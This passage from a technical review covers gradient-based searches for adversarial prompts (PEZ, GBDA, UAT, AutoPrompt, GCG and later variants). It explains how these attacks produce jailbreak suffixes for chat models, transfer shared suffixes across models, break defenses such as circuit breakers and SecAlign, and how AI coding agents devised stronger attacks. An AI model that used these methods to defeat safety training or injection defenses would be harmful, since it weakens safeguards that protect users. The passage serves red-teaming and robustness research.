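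BinaryConnect also limits the stored weights to the range from −1 to +1 after each update, because larger values would not change the rounded weights. PEZ's published algorithm has no such limit. In the toy case with a constant pull to the right, PEZ's vector would reach 3.0 after 20 steps, even though token 1 was already nearest after the fourth. If a change elsewhere in the prompt then reversed the gradient, PEZ would need 17 steps to return to token 0. AdamW, the optimizer Wen and colleagues used for images, can shrink the vectors slightly at each step, which would limit this drift but not rule it out.

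### How PEZ differs from GBDA

To attack a chat model, a red-teamer can run PEZ on the suffix alone and minimize the loss on the target string, as with GBDA. GBDA gives the model a blend of tokens, computes the exact gradient of the loss for that blend and the noise it has drawn, and applies the gradient to the scores that produced the blend. PEZ gives the model real tokens, so its gradient is exact for a prompt that someone could type, but it applies that gradient to a different vector. At the fourth step of the first toy case, PEZ measures the gradient at 0 and applies it at 0.45.

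The two methods can therefore mislead an attacker in different ways. In the earlier GBDA example with embeddings of −1 and +1, an even blend had a loss of zero although each real token had a loss of 1. PEZ would keep switching between the two tokens, but it would measure a loss of 1 every time. The losses PEZ measures have no discretization gap because it rounds the prompt first, though converting the tokens to text and back can still change some of them, as with GBDA. However, PEZ can step in the wrong direction, since it may follow gradients measured at "tea" all the way to "ink" before measuring whether "ink" has a lower loss.

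For a 20-token suffix on the smallest Llama 2 model, whose embeddings have 4,096 numbers each, PEZ also stores only about 82,000 numbers, while GBDA stores 640,000 scores. GBDA ends with a probability distribution, so the attacker can draw and test a hundred different prompts from it. A PEZ run returns one prompt, or the best few if the attacker saves them along the way. To get more variety, the attacker has to run PEZ again from other random tokens.

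### Prompts for image generators

In the image experiments, Wen and colleagues used CLIP, a model that converts pictures and texts into vectors, giving similar vectors to a picture and a text that describes it. The loss was 1 minus the cosine similarity between the prompt's vector and the target picture's vector. They ran PEZ for 3,000 steps, then gave the prompt to the image generator Stable Diffusion, which uses the same text encoder. They did not have to compute gradients through the image generator, which would have taken much more computation.

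They scored each generated picture by its similarity to the target, measured with a larger CLIP model that was not used in the optimization. Higher scores are better. They used 100 pictures from each of four collections: LAION (images from the web), MS COCO (everyday photographs), Celeb-A (celebrity portraits) and Lexica.art (AI-generated paintings). The strongest competitor was CLIP Interrogator, which writes a caption for the picture and then adds phrases from a bank of more than 100,000, including artists' names.

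| Method | Tokens | LAION | MS COCO | Celeb-A | Lexica.art |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 8 | 0.697 | 0.674 | 0.602 | 0.711 |
| AutoPrompt-SGD | 8 | 0.689 | 0.669 | 0.595 | 0.702 |
| FluentPrompt | 8 | 0.688 | 0.671 | 0.583 | 0.702 |
| CLIP Interrogator | about 77 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.558 | 0.762 |
| CLIP Interrogator | 8 | 0.539 | 0.575 | 0.360 | 0.532 |
| Soft prompt | 8 | 0.408 | 0.420 | 0.451 | 0.554 |

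With 8 tokens, PEZ scored close to CLIP Interrogator, which used about 77, on LAION and MS COCO. It scored higher on portraits, for which CLIP Interrogator's phrase bank has few suitable words. When CLIP Interrogator was also limited to 8 tokens, PEZ scored far higher. AutoPrompt-SGD and FluentPrompt provide a better test of PEZ's update because they used the same number of tokens and the same information as PEZ. PEZ scored higher than both on all four collections, but only by 0.003 to 0.019, and Wen and colleagues give no standard errors. The stalling problem is real, but a well-tuned rounding method evidently avoids most of it.

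Although Stable Diffusion and CLIP share a text encoder, the soft prompt scored worst on LAION and MS COCO, and only the 8-token CLIP Interrogator scored worse on the other two collections. Free vectors can probably raise the similarity score in ways that have little to do with the picture, and requiring real tokens limits this. Longer prompts caused a milder version of the same problem. They always lowered the loss, but the generated pictures stopped improving at about 16 tokens.

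The prompts mixed real words with gibberish and sometimes emojis. For one picture, they included "milkyway" and "campfire", the picture's two main elements. Wen and colleagues warned that prompt optimization can get around content filters that only block particular words.

### Prompts for classifying text

In the language experiments, Wen and colleagues looked for ten tokens to place before a film review so that a language model would classify it correctly. Each review came with the template "It was", and the model's prediction for the next word, "positive" or "negative", served as its answer. They optimized the prompts on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and tested the best five from each method on larger models. One version of PEZ added a small term to the loss that rewarded fluent prompts. The table gives the percentage of reviews that each model classified correctly.

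| Prompt | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 XL | T5-LM-XL | OPT-2.7B | OPT-6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template only | 80.8 | 73.9 | 52.8 | 72.5 | 58.7 |
| AutoPrompt-SGD | 87.6 | 78.2 | 56.0 | 73.7 | 65.3 |
| FluentPrompt | 88.3 | 78.5 | 55.6 | 70.4 | 61.7 |
| PEZ without the fluency term | 88.1 | 77.8 | 61.1 | 76.9 | 71.7 |
| PEZ with the fluency term | 88.1 | 79.7 | 63.3 | 77.2 | 72.4 |

On GPT-2 Large, the methods were almost equal, with FluentPrompt slightly ahead. PEZ's advantage appeared when the prompts were transferred to other models. On Meta's OPT-6.7B, PEZ's prompts reached 72.4%, about 14 points more than the template alone and 7 more than AutoPrompt-SGD. The standard errors there were just under 2 points, so the advantage is unlikely to be chance. On GPT-2 XL, the standard errors were around 3 points, too large for the differences between methods to mean much.

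Restricting the prompt to real tokens lowered accuracy. On GPT-2 Large, a soft prompt reached 93.4% accuracy, 5 points more than PEZ. On sorting news articles into four topics, the soft prompt reached 92.8% and PEZ 77.1%, although PEZ beat the two rounding methods by more than 2 points. With only two example articles per topic, PEZ raised accuracy from 58.3% to 70.9%, and each run took about five minutes.

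### PEZ as a baseline in 2026

Researchers who work on image models still use PEZ as a point of comparison. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) lists it among the common methods for reconstructing a prompt from a picture. *Dual Inversion for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compares it with three other published methods and a new one. Of the five methods, PEZ produced the prompts and pictures that matched the targets least well on all three collections. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 and targets from MS COCO, PEZ scored 0.725 for image similarity and the new method 0.906. These scores aren't comparable with those from 2023 because the tests used different models. PEZ also took 191 seconds per picture, about ten times as long as the new method.

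Part of that difference comes from the starting noise rather than the prompts. An image generator starts from random noise, and Liu and colleagues also reconstruct the noise that would lead to the target picture, which PEZ doesn't attempt. Without that stage, their method's score on another collection, DiffusionDB, fell from 0.928 to 0.807. PEZ scored 0.720 there, so the new method's prompts were still clearly better. The method produces them without gradients, using one model to describe the picture and a language model to turn the description into candidate prompts.

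A more serious challenge to the 2023 results concerns transfer between models. In *AdaBoosting Text Prompts for Vision-Language Models*, Jin, Sung and colleagues (2026) used PEZ to learn 16 tokens to place beside each class name, such as "pug", so that CLIP would classify pictures more accurately. With 16 labeled pictures per class, PEZ raised a small CLIP model's average accuracy over eleven datasets from 56.0% to 61.1%. With one labeled picture per class, accuracy fell to 42.4%, presumably because PEZ fitted the tokens to that picture. Jin and colleagues then moved the prompts learned from 16 pictures per class to a larger CLIP model, which classified only 53.0% of the pictures correctly with them, compared with 71.1% with a plain template.

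Jin and colleagues blame the loss on the gibberish, which they think works like a code that only the original model can use. That may be partly right, but the prompts from 2023 weren't coherent English either, and they transferred well. Removing the fluency term lowered accuracy on OPT-6.7B by less than a point. The models' starting points may matter more. With only the template, OPT-6.7B was not far above the 50% expected from guessing, so even a few relevant words could help it. The larger CLIP model was already doing well, so its accuracy had further to fall when odd tokens were added. Jin and colleagues also had to adapt PEZ to classify pictures, which it was not designed to do, and this may account for some of the loss.

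## How UAT, AutoPrompt and GCG change one token at a time

UAT, AutoPrompt and GCG use the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens would lower the loss, and they differ mainly in how thoroughly they test those candidates before making a replacement. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced this way of estimating to attack classifiers that read text one character at a time.

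### Estimating a swap from the gradient

Suppose one position of a prompt holds token a, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's embedding. Replacing a with token b changes the loss by approximately

L(b) − L(a) ≈ (e_b − e_a) · g

This first-order estimate assumes that the slope at a stays the same all the way to b. In the earlier example, "tea" was at (1, 0), "ink" at (0, 1) and "jam" at (1, 1), and the gradient was (1, −0.5). The estimate is −1.5 for swapping "tea" for "ink" and −0.5 for swapping it for "jam". GBDA uses the same dot products to adjust its scores gradually, whereas HotFlip uses them to pick a replacement directly.

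Papers on these methods usually write the estimate in terms of one-hot vectors. A one-hot vector has an entry for every token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the token in use and 0 for the rest. Replacing a with b moves the 1 from a's entry to b's, so the estimated change is the gradient at b's entry minus the gradient at a's. The result is the same, because the gradient at any token's entry is the dot product of its embedding with g.

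The estimate takes little compute because one forward and one backward run of the model give the gradient at every position. Dot products with the gradient then estimate the effect of every possible swap, even the 640,000 in a 20-token suffix. To change several characters, Ebrahimi and colleagues use beam search, which keeps a few partly changed texts at each stage and extends each of them. With b texts kept and r changes allowed, HotFlip needs about b × r forward runs and as many backward runs. Testing every change exactly would multiply the number of forward runs by the length of the text and the size of the alphabet.

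HotFlip worked well against its original target, a classifier that sorts news articles into four topics. It could change up to a tenth of the characters, and it made the classifier choose a wrong topic with at least 90% confidence for more than 90% of the articles. It did much worse at swapping whole words in film reviews, where Ebrahimi and colleagues required each new word to be close in meaning to the old one. They found only 41 successful examples with one or two swaps, 2% of the reviews that the classifier had labeled correctly. An attacker writing a suffix for a chat model can swap in words of any meaning.

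But the estimate can be badly wrong, because swapping a token moves far from the point where the gradient was computed. In one of the PEZ examples, the loss fell from 0.8 at token 0 to zero at 0.4, then rose to 0.3 at token 1. The gradient at token 0 is −2, so the estimated change from switching to token 1 is −2, which would make the loss negative. The true change is −0.5. The estimate has the right sign here, but it would have the wrong sign if the loss at token 1 were above 0.8.

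*TAO-Attack* (2026) points out that the dot product mixes direction and distance. Suppose the gradient is (−1, 0), so the loss falls fastest to the right. A token one unit to the right gets an estimate of −1. A token two units to the right and five units up gets −2 and ranks higher, even though it lies mostly off to the side and more than five times as far away, where a straight-line estimate is less reliable. *TAO-Attack* proposes prioritizing direction, and reports that this raised success rates and reduced the number of steps.

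### Trusting the estimate or testing it

Suppose a suffix has a loss of 2.0 and an attacker is considering three swaps:

| Swap | Position | Predicted change | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "salt" to "fog" | 4 | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| "lamp" to "jam" | 9 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| "salt" to "rye" | 4 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

An attacker who trusts the predictions makes the first swap, and the loss rises to 2.3. Running the model on all three candidates takes three more forward passes and shows that the second is best, because it lowers the loss to 1.5.

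In its basic form, UAT (Universal Adversarial Triggers) chooses tokens by the estimate alone. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) describes a search for a short run of tokens that would cause the same error when placed before any input. The method averages the gradient over a batch of inputs and, at each position, chooses the token with the lowest estimate. It then replaces the tokens, computes a new gradient and repeats.

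In the full method, Wallace and colleagues also run the model on several of the tokens with the best estimates at each position and keep the versions with the lowest true loss. Considering more than one candidate greatly improved the results. According to Mazeika and colleagues, HarmBench's adaptation skips this testing and updates each token once from the estimate alone. A low score for UAT in HarmBench is therefore evidence about the estimate, but much weaker evidence about the 2019 method.

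That method worked well against the models of its day. Three words placed before positive film reviews lowered a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. A six-token trigger made the smallest GPT-2 model produce explicitly racist text in 63 of 100 samples, and the same trigger worked 58% of the time on a version three times as large. But GPT-2 had no safety training to overcome. Wallace and colleagues also tried taking a small gradient step and rounding to the nearest token each time, which converged more slowly than the swap estimate. Wen and colleagues later compared similar rounding methods with PEZ.

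Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) designed AutoPrompt to find out what language models already know, not to attack them. At every step, it picks one position, shortlists the k tokens with the best gradient estimates there, runs the model on each of the k resulting prompts, and carries the best prompt forward. It computes the gradient on one batch of examples and tests the candidates on another, so a token is less likely to be chosen just because it suits a few particular examples.

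With prompts found this way, the language model RoBERTa classified 91.4% of film reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for a prompt that Shin and colleagues wrote by hand. BERT classified 82.3% correctly with the automated prompts and 63.2% with the handwritten one. AutoPrompt-SGD, from the PEZ experiments, does not test a shortlist, so its results are weak evidence of how well AutoPrompt itself works.

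AutoPrompt's weakness is that it picks a position before testing whether a good swap exists there. In the example, if it picks position 4, it tests "fog" and "rye" and uses "rye", which lowers the loss by only 0.1. It would have to pick position 9 to find "jam".

### How GCG searches every position

GCG, short for Greedy Coordinate Gradient, removes this restriction. Zou and colleagues describe it as a simple extension of AutoPrompt. Each step has four parts:

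1. Run the model forward and backward once to get the gradient at every suffix position.
2. At each position, shortlist the k tokens with the best estimates.
3. Draw B swaps at random from all the shortlists together.
4. Run the model on each of the B resulting suffixes and keep the one with the lowest loss.

In their experiments, Zou and colleagues shortlisted 256 tokens at each of 20 positions, which gives 5,120 candidates, and tested 512 of them per step. Each candidate therefore had about a 10% chance of being tested at a given step. If GCG misses a good swap, it may well test that swap later, provided the swap stays on the shortlist. GCG can't test a swap while the estimate wrongly ranks it below the top 256 for its position.

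The published algorithm keeps the best of the tested swaps even if all of them raise the loss. This may help the search leave a suffix that no single swap can improve, but it also means the attacker should save the best suffix found so far, as with PEZ.

Zou and colleagues gave AutoPrompt the same shortlist size and the same 512 tests per step as GCG, so that the two methods would use the same amount of computation. They attribute GCG's advantage to searching all positions, but GCG may also have done better because it tested more distinct swaps. A shortlist of 256 tokens at one position allows at most 256 different swaps, so at least half of AutoPrompt's 512 tests would be repeats if the experiment followed the description exactly. GCG's draws from 5,120 candidates would nearly all be different.

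### One suffix for many requests

The basic version of GCG finds a suffix for one request on one model. The suffix can exploit details specific to that request, but the attacker has to run the search again for each new request.

The multi-prompt version of GCG searches for a single suffix that works on many requests. Each request has its own target string, and the method picks the swap that gives the lowest total loss across all of them. Suppose one swap changes the losses on two requests by −1.0 and +0.6, and another changes each by −0.3. The first swap is better for the first request, but the method prefers the second because its total change is lower, −0.6 against −0.4. When shortlisting tokens, Zou and colleagues also limit the length of each request's gradient so that one request with a very steep loss can't dominate the sum.

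GCG starts with one request and adds another each time the suffix works on all the current ones. This gave better results than optimizing for all the requests from the start. It seems plausible that a suffix that already works on a few requests is a better starting point than an arbitrary one. With an arbitrary suffix, the loss on every request is high, and the summed gradient may not point to useful token changes.

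The transfer version of GCG adds up losses over several models and several requests. The models must share a vocabulary for their gradients to be added, because entry 500 has to be the same token in each. Zou and colleagues used two sizes of Vicuna, and in another run added two sizes of Guanaco, another fine-tuned open model. HarmBench's version uses two sizes each of Llama 2 and Vicuna. The attacker hopes that a suffix that works on several models relies less on the quirks of any one of them, and so will also work on closed models.

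A shared suffix is easy to reuse because doing so requires neither the model's weights nor any computing power. It is also easier to block, since a developer who discovers it can filter out that one string. *AmpleGCG* gives this as a reason for producing many suffixes rather than one.

### GCG against PEZ, GBDA and AutoPrompt

Zou and colleagues compared GCG with PEZ, GBDA and AutoPrompt on Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B Chat. Each method optimized 20 tokens for 500 steps. PEZ and GBDA each optimized 16 prompts from different random starting points, and only the best one counted.

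The comparison had three parts. In the first, each method optimized a whole prompt for each of 100 harmful strings, to make the model output that string exactly. The strings in this collection average 16 tokens. In the second, each method searched for a separate suffix for each of 100 harmful requests, and any reasonable attempt to comply counted as a success. In the third, each method searched for one suffix that worked on 25 requests, and Zou and colleagues then tested it on 100 others. The table gives success rates in percent, except in the loss column.

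| Model | Method | Exact strings | Loss on exact strings | Separate suffixes | Shared suffix, 25 original requests | Shared suffix, 100 new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | GBDA | 0 | 2.9 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Vicuna 7B | PEZ | 0 | 2.3 | 11 | 4 | 3 |
| Vicuna 7B | AutoPrompt | 25 | 0.5 | 95 | 96 | 98 |
| Vicuna 7B | GCG | 88 | 0.1 | 99 | 100 | 98 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | GBDA | 0 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
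| Llama 2 7B Chat | PEZ | 0 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | AutoPrompt | 3 | 0.9 | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | GCG | 57 | 0.3 | 56 | 88 | 84 |

PEZ and GBDA failed almost completely. On Llama 2, PEZ's loss was 4.5 and GCG's was 0.3. If the loss is an average per token, as is usual, these correspond to a typical probability for each token of the string of about 1% with PEZ and about 74% with GCG. PEZ was therefore far from producing the strings, and a few more steps would probably not have helped.

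However, GCG used roughly ten times as much computation as PEZ. Its 512 tests per step add up to 256,000 forward runs over 500 steps. Sixteen PEZ prompts need 8,000 forward and 8,000 backward runs, equivalent to about 24,000 forward runs if a backward run takes twice as much computation. AutoPrompt used as much computation as GCG and also beat PEZ and GBDA easily, so the results don't show how much of the advantage came from testing real swaps and how much from more computation.

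GCG's advantage over AutoPrompt depends on the task. When the goal was to make Llama 2 produce an exact string, GCG succeeded on 57% of strings and AutoPrompt on 3%. When each request got its own suffix, the two methods did about equally well on Vicuna, and GCG led 56% to 45% on Llama 2. With 100 requests, that 11-point difference could be due to chance.

Oddly, GCG's shared suffix did much better on Llama 2 than suffixes tailored to each request, with 84% on requests not used to optimize it, against 56% for the tailored ones. One possible explanation is that a tailored suffix can make the target string likely through some quirk of the request that doesn't help produce the rest of the answer, whereas a shared suffix has to work in a more general way. But AutoPrompt's results were the reverse, with 35% for the shared suffix and 45% for separate ones. Each shared-suffix figure also comes from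 a single suffix, and another run might have found a much better or worse one.

The new requests may not have differed much from the original ones, either. Mazeika and colleagues removed near-duplicates from AdvBench, the collection that Zou and colleagues used, and counted only 58 distinct behaviors among about 500 requests. Some of the 100 new requests must therefore have closely resembled one another, and some probably resembled the 25 original ones too. Later papers sometimes quote the highest success rates. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026), for example, cites 100% on Vicuna and 88% on Llama 2, which are the results on the 25 requests used to find the suffix.

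A second comparison, from the 2023 competition on hidden triggers, supports the same conclusion. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports how well each method's prompts elicited the strings the model had been trained to produce. On a scale from 0 to 1, PEZ scored 0.052, GBDA 0.056, UAT 0.030 and GCG 0.987. The GCG score is an entrant's best run while the others are baselines, so some of the gap may come from tuning, but tuning seems unlikely to explain a nearly 20-fold difference.

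GCG was hardly any better than random guessing at finding the original triggers. It scored 0.167 for similarity to the true phrases, while random sentences scored about 0.14. Many different inputs evidently lead to the same output, so a successful suffix shows that a model can produce that output but not what would normally cause it.

### What the search costs

Mazeika and colleagues found that GCG took 20 minutes to produce one test case for a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100, a data-center graphics processor. At that rate, producing one test case for each of HarmBench's 400 text behaviors would take about five and a half days on one A100. Larger models take longer. The multi-prompt version spreads the computing time over many requests, which is one reason to use it even when the attacker has the weights.

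Nearly all this time goes into testing candidates. With 512 tests per step, the gradient accounts for less than 1% of the computation if a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass. Some of the testing is redundant because the request before the suffix is the same in all 512 candidates. HarmBench's code can store the model's intermediate results for that part and reuse them, which helps most when a behavior comes with a long text.

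Many current systems process long documents or web pages, where an attacker may hide instructions for the model, an attack known as prompt injection. *FlashRT* (2026) notes that GCG-style searches still need a great deal of computation and GPU memory on such long inputs, and presents a framework that reduces both.

Another way to save time is to change more than one token per step. *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) introduced I-GCG, a variant of GCG that combines several of the best single-token swaps. Two swaps that each lower the loss may raise it together, as in the "New Angeles" example, so I-GCG has to test the combinations too. *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) argues that these extra tests take too much computation. Its method, MAGIC, uses the gradient to choose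 which positions to change, then replaces tokens at several of them at once.

*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) removes the backward run by using a linear map to predict the gradient from the model's internal state during a forward run. The prediction need not be exact, because it is used only to shortlist swaps, which are then compared by their true loss. By the arithmetic above, skipping the backward run would save little time when each step has 512 tests, but it should matter more for versions of GCG that test only a few candidates.

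The gradient may contribute less to GCG than its name suggests. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) compared GCG with a search that tests random swaps, giving both the same starting suffix, number of steps and number of candidates, and GCG did not do significantly better. If the gradient's estimate is often wrong about distant tokens, a shortlist based on it may not be much better than a random one, and most of the improvement would come from testing the candidates. However, the experiment was part of an investigation into why GCG fails against SecAlign, a defense that trains models to ignore injected instructions. Two searches can easily look equal when both make little progress, so the gradient might still help on a model that GCG can break.

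### Changing the goal of the search

A faster search still only makes the target opening more likely, which doesn't guarantee a harmful answer. In an example from *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025), GCG found a suffix that raised the probability of the target opening above 60% on Google's Gemma 1.1 7B, but the answer that followed was harmless.

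Their alternative is to maximize the expected harmfulness of the model's whole answer, as scored by a judge. The search can't compute a gradient through the choice of words in an answer, so Geisler and colleagues use REINFORCE, a standard technique from reinforcement learning. At each step, the model produces a few answers y₁ to y_K, and the judge gives each one a score R. The loss is

L = −Σᵢ (Rᵢ − average score of the other answers) · log p(yᵢ | prompt)

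Suppose the bakery's model gives three answers to a request for the secret scone recipe. One contains the recipe and scores 1, while a refusal and a joke both score 0. The answer with the recipe has a weight of 1 − 0 = 1, and the refusal and the joke each have a weight of 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. Lowering the loss therefore makes the answer with the recipe more likely and the other two less likely.

The search can be hard to start because a well-trained model may refuse every time. All the scores and weights are then 0, which gives the search no direction. Geisler and colleagues therefore add to the set of answers one that begins with the usual target string or one from an earlier successful attack. They also adjust the weights slightly so that the search moves away from the current answers if all of them are harmless. Once the model produces a harmful answer, they keep it in the set.

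Changing only GCG's objective to the new one roughly doubled its success rate on HarmBench's standard behaviors for Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Success rose from 2% to 50% against a version of Llama 3 with circuit breakers, a defense that disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. Testing with ordinary GCG alone would therefore have made that defense seem much stronger than it was.

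Each step takes more compute with the new objective, because the model has to write answers and each candidate suffix has to be tested against several of them. As with the loss based on a safety classifier, the search can exploit the judge's mistakes, so HarmBench forbids optimizing against the classifier that computes its final scores and supplies a different one for attacks to use. This separation is imperfect because the two classifiers share some mistakes. On 600 answers labeled by people, the final classifier made 41 errors and the other made 51, and 26 of these were on the same answers.

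*Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) lists several other successors to GCG, including DSN, which also penalizes refusals, and SlotGCG, which addresses where in the prompt to insert the tokens. The paper's own method replaces one long search with many short ones, then continues only from the promising suffixes. This approach is consistent with the apparent overfitting that Zou and colleagues saw in long runs.

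### Comparing the successors

Papers that introduce a new variant usually report that it beats GCG, but they often use different models, judges and amounts of computation. *Claudini* compared 33 existing methods more evenly, using the same compute budget and suffix length, then had AI coding agents try to design better ones. The agents could read the code and results of the existing methods, write a new algorithm, test it and try again.

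One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that labels messages as safe or unsafe. An attack succeeded if the model labeled a harmful request as safe. The agents developed their algorithms on one request, and the final test used 40 others. The table shows the three existing methods that *Claudini* (2026) reports in most detail, along with the best algorithm from each of two runs by an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6.

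| Method | Loss on the development request | Loss on the 40 test requests | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-GCG | 0.02 | 0.91 | 47.5% |
| MAC | 0.03 | 1.02 | 40% |
| TAO | 0.01 | 1.23 | 30% |
| Agent, run 1 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 75% |
| Agent, run 2 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 80% |

I-GCG, from 2024, was the best of the existing methods. TAO had the lowest loss on the development request but the highest on the test requests, so performance on a single request was a poor guide to which method was best. The agents' algorithms did worse than the existing methods on the development request but much better on the test requests.

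The 80% success rate is probably a little too high. Each agent run produced 100 algorithms, and *Claudini* reports the one with the highest success rate on the test requests themselves, which favors lucky results. With only 40 requests, each success adds 2.5 percentage points. But luck is unlikely to explain a lead of more than 30 points, and two independent runs reached similar rates with quite different algorithms.

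The agents also developed algorithms on a harmless task, which was to make small models output random tokens. The best of these algorithms then achieved 100% success in prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist it, compared with 82% for the best existing method after tuning. Ordinary GCG may have been no better than random swaps in the 2025 result on SecAlign, but better token-swap searches can evidently break at least one model trained in this way.

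The agents made most of their progress by combining and tuning parts of known attacks, and they rarely came up with new ideas. The Claude agent's best loss on the random-token task was 0.12 when it started with the full library and 2.12 when it started with only GCG. Zou and colleagues had also built GCG from existing parts, and much of the later improvement seems to have come from finding better combinations.

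## Why PEZ and GBDA often fail on chat models, and attempts to repair them

PEZ and GBDA almost never broke Llama 2 in the comparison by Zou and colleagues. GCG often broke the same model, so working suffixes existed and the other two methods missed them. A month before GCG appeared, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) had no stronger attack for comparison when they had to determine, in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, whether failed attacks meant that a model was safe.

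### Attacks that the optimizers missed

Carlini and colleagues tried GBDA and ARCA, a token-swap method that uses gradients to shortlist tokens and then tests them. Each attack could choose up to 30 tokens in a user's message, and it succeeded if the reply contained a specified toxic phrase of one to three tokens. The attacker couldn't change the marker between the message and the reply, which opens the model's turn. Earlier tests of ARCA had let the attacker control the tokens right before the output, which is much easier.

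The table gives success rates in percent, with the adversarial tokens placed before or after the user's question. GPT-2 had no chat or safety training. This version of LLaMA was trained to chat but not to refuse, and Vicuna's fine-tuning also discouraged toxic replies.

| Model | ARCA, before | GBDA, before | ARCA, after | GBDA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67 | 12 | 84 | 16 |
| LLaMA | 2 | 1 | 61 | 10 |
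| Vicuna | 6 | 0 | 8 | 1 |

The judge only searched for the phrase, so it counted an attack as successful even when Vicuna swore and then said it was kidding. GBDA still did badly on every model, including GPT-2, which has no safety training, so safety training can't be the whole reason GBDA fails.

The low scores on Vicuna could mean the model was robust or the attacks were weak. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues built tests with known solutions. They took a short text from Wikipedia, put up to a million token sequences in front of it, and recorded which token GPT-2 produced next. After "Barack", for example, the next token is almost always "Obama", but if "The first name [" comes before "Barack", GPT-2 may close the bracket instead. They chose as the target a rare output with a probability of about one in a million. The attack had to find a sequence that produced it.

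GBDA solved 3.1% of these tests and ARCA 11.1%. With ten times as many tokens, GBDA solved 9.5% and ARCA 30.6%. Brute force necessarily solved all of them, because it had produced the tests. It also used far more attempts than a normal attack would, so the comparison doesn't hold compute equal. But the tests show that both optimizers usually miss solutions on a small model with no defenses. Carlini and colleagues didn't test PEZ.

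They also attacked four open models that accept pictures, using ordinary gradient descent on the pixels. All four produced the chosen toxic text every time, within 500 steps. These models convert a picture into vectors and feed them to the language model alongside the token embeddings, so changing the pixels is much like optimizing a soft prompt, and the attacker never has to round the result to tokens.

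The attack could change the picture by any amount, and its success shows only that harmful input vectors exist, not that any text would have the same effect. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack might work, and GCG's results on Vicuna soon supported the conjecture.

### What a failed search can show

Suppose a red-teamer thinks there is a 50% chance that some suffix breaks a model. A search that finds such a suffix only 3.1% of the time when one exists then fails. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a working suffix exists is now

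(0.5 × 0.969) / (0.5 × 0.969 + 0.5) ≈ 49%

The red-teamer has learned almost nothing from the failure. If the search would have found an existing suffix 90% of the time, the same failure would lower the chance that one exists to 9%. The 3.1% comes from GPT-2 and won't be exactly right for a chat model, but the calculation shows why red-teamers need to measure a search's hit rate before treating its failures as strong evidence that no suffix exists. Running a weak search many times doesn't necessarily help, since the runs may all fail for the same reason.

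Geisler and colleagues point out in their work on the REINFORCE objective that even a perfect optimizer can fail if its loss doesn't track harmfulness. A low success rate can therefore come from a safe model, a weak search or a badly chosen target string.

### Possible causes

Researchers have proposed several reasons why PEZ and GBDA do so badly, but have tested few of them directly. One possible reason for GBDA's failures is the discretization gap. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger et al., 2024) notes that nothing in GBDA pushes its probabilities to settle on one token, and tests a repair described below. The gap can't explain PEZ's failures in the same way, because PEZ measures every loss on real tokens.

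Poor settings are a better-tested explanation. Geisler and colleagues tried 256 configurations of GBDA on Vicuna, half of them with an annealing schedule from *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming*. The tuned version succeeded on 40% of requests after a minute each, while GBDA succeeded on 4% in tests by Zou and colleagues. The two experiments differ in more than tuning, and the 40% counts every answer without a refusal phrase as a success. Some of those answers may not have been harmful, because the target string's probability stayed low even with tuning. Tuning probably helps GBDA a good deal, but it didn't close the gap to the strongest attacks.

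Large distances between token embeddings could slow PEZ down. In the earlier example, PEZ took four steps to switch to a token 1 unit away. At the same speed, it would need 34 steps to switch to a token 10 units away, and it would compute the gradient at the old token until it switched. A higher learning rate reduces the number of steps but can move the vector past good tokens.

This explanation is plausible but unproven. Some token-swap methods take distance into account. *TAO-Attack* ranks swaps by direction first, and Faster-GCG adds a term for the distance between tokens, according to *Mask-GCG* (2025). Any gains from these changes are only indirect evidence about PEZ.

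A suspected problem closely related to distance is that the gradient may point the wrong way over a jump as large as a whole token. GCG did no better than random swaps against SecAlign, which suggests that its gradients were of little use there. But PEZ relies entirely on gradients measured at real tokens and works well for image prompts, so such gradients must be useful for at least some tasks.

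Unlike GCG and AutoPrompt, PEZ and GBDA also don't test a shortlist of actual token swaps at each step. But GCG and AutoPrompt used more computation, so the effect of this testing is hard to isolate.

Finally, safety training makes the target string very unlikely. This probably makes the attack harder because the prompt has to change the model's internal state by a larger amount. A weak gradient is a less likely cause, because the gradient at the model's output is stronger when the target token is unlikely. If the target's first token has probability p, the derivative of −log p with respect to the model's raw score for that token is p − 1, which is −0.98 when p is 0.02 and −0.4 when p is 0.6.

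Experiments by Carlini and colleagues fit this explanation, since ARCA's success rate fell from 84% on GPT-2 to 8% on Vicuna, and GBDA's fell from 16% to 1%. But the models differ in many other ways, and GBDA's success rate was already low on GPT-2.

### Evidence from other tasks

The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge helps separate the effect of safety training from the other causes. The organizers trained a model to produce 100 strings, each in response to ten hidden triggers. Every string therefore had working prompts, and the model had learned to produce it rather than to refuse. Most entrants came close to a perfect score for eliciting the strings, and even simple evolutionary searches without gradients could elicit them. But PEZ and GBDA scored close to zero.

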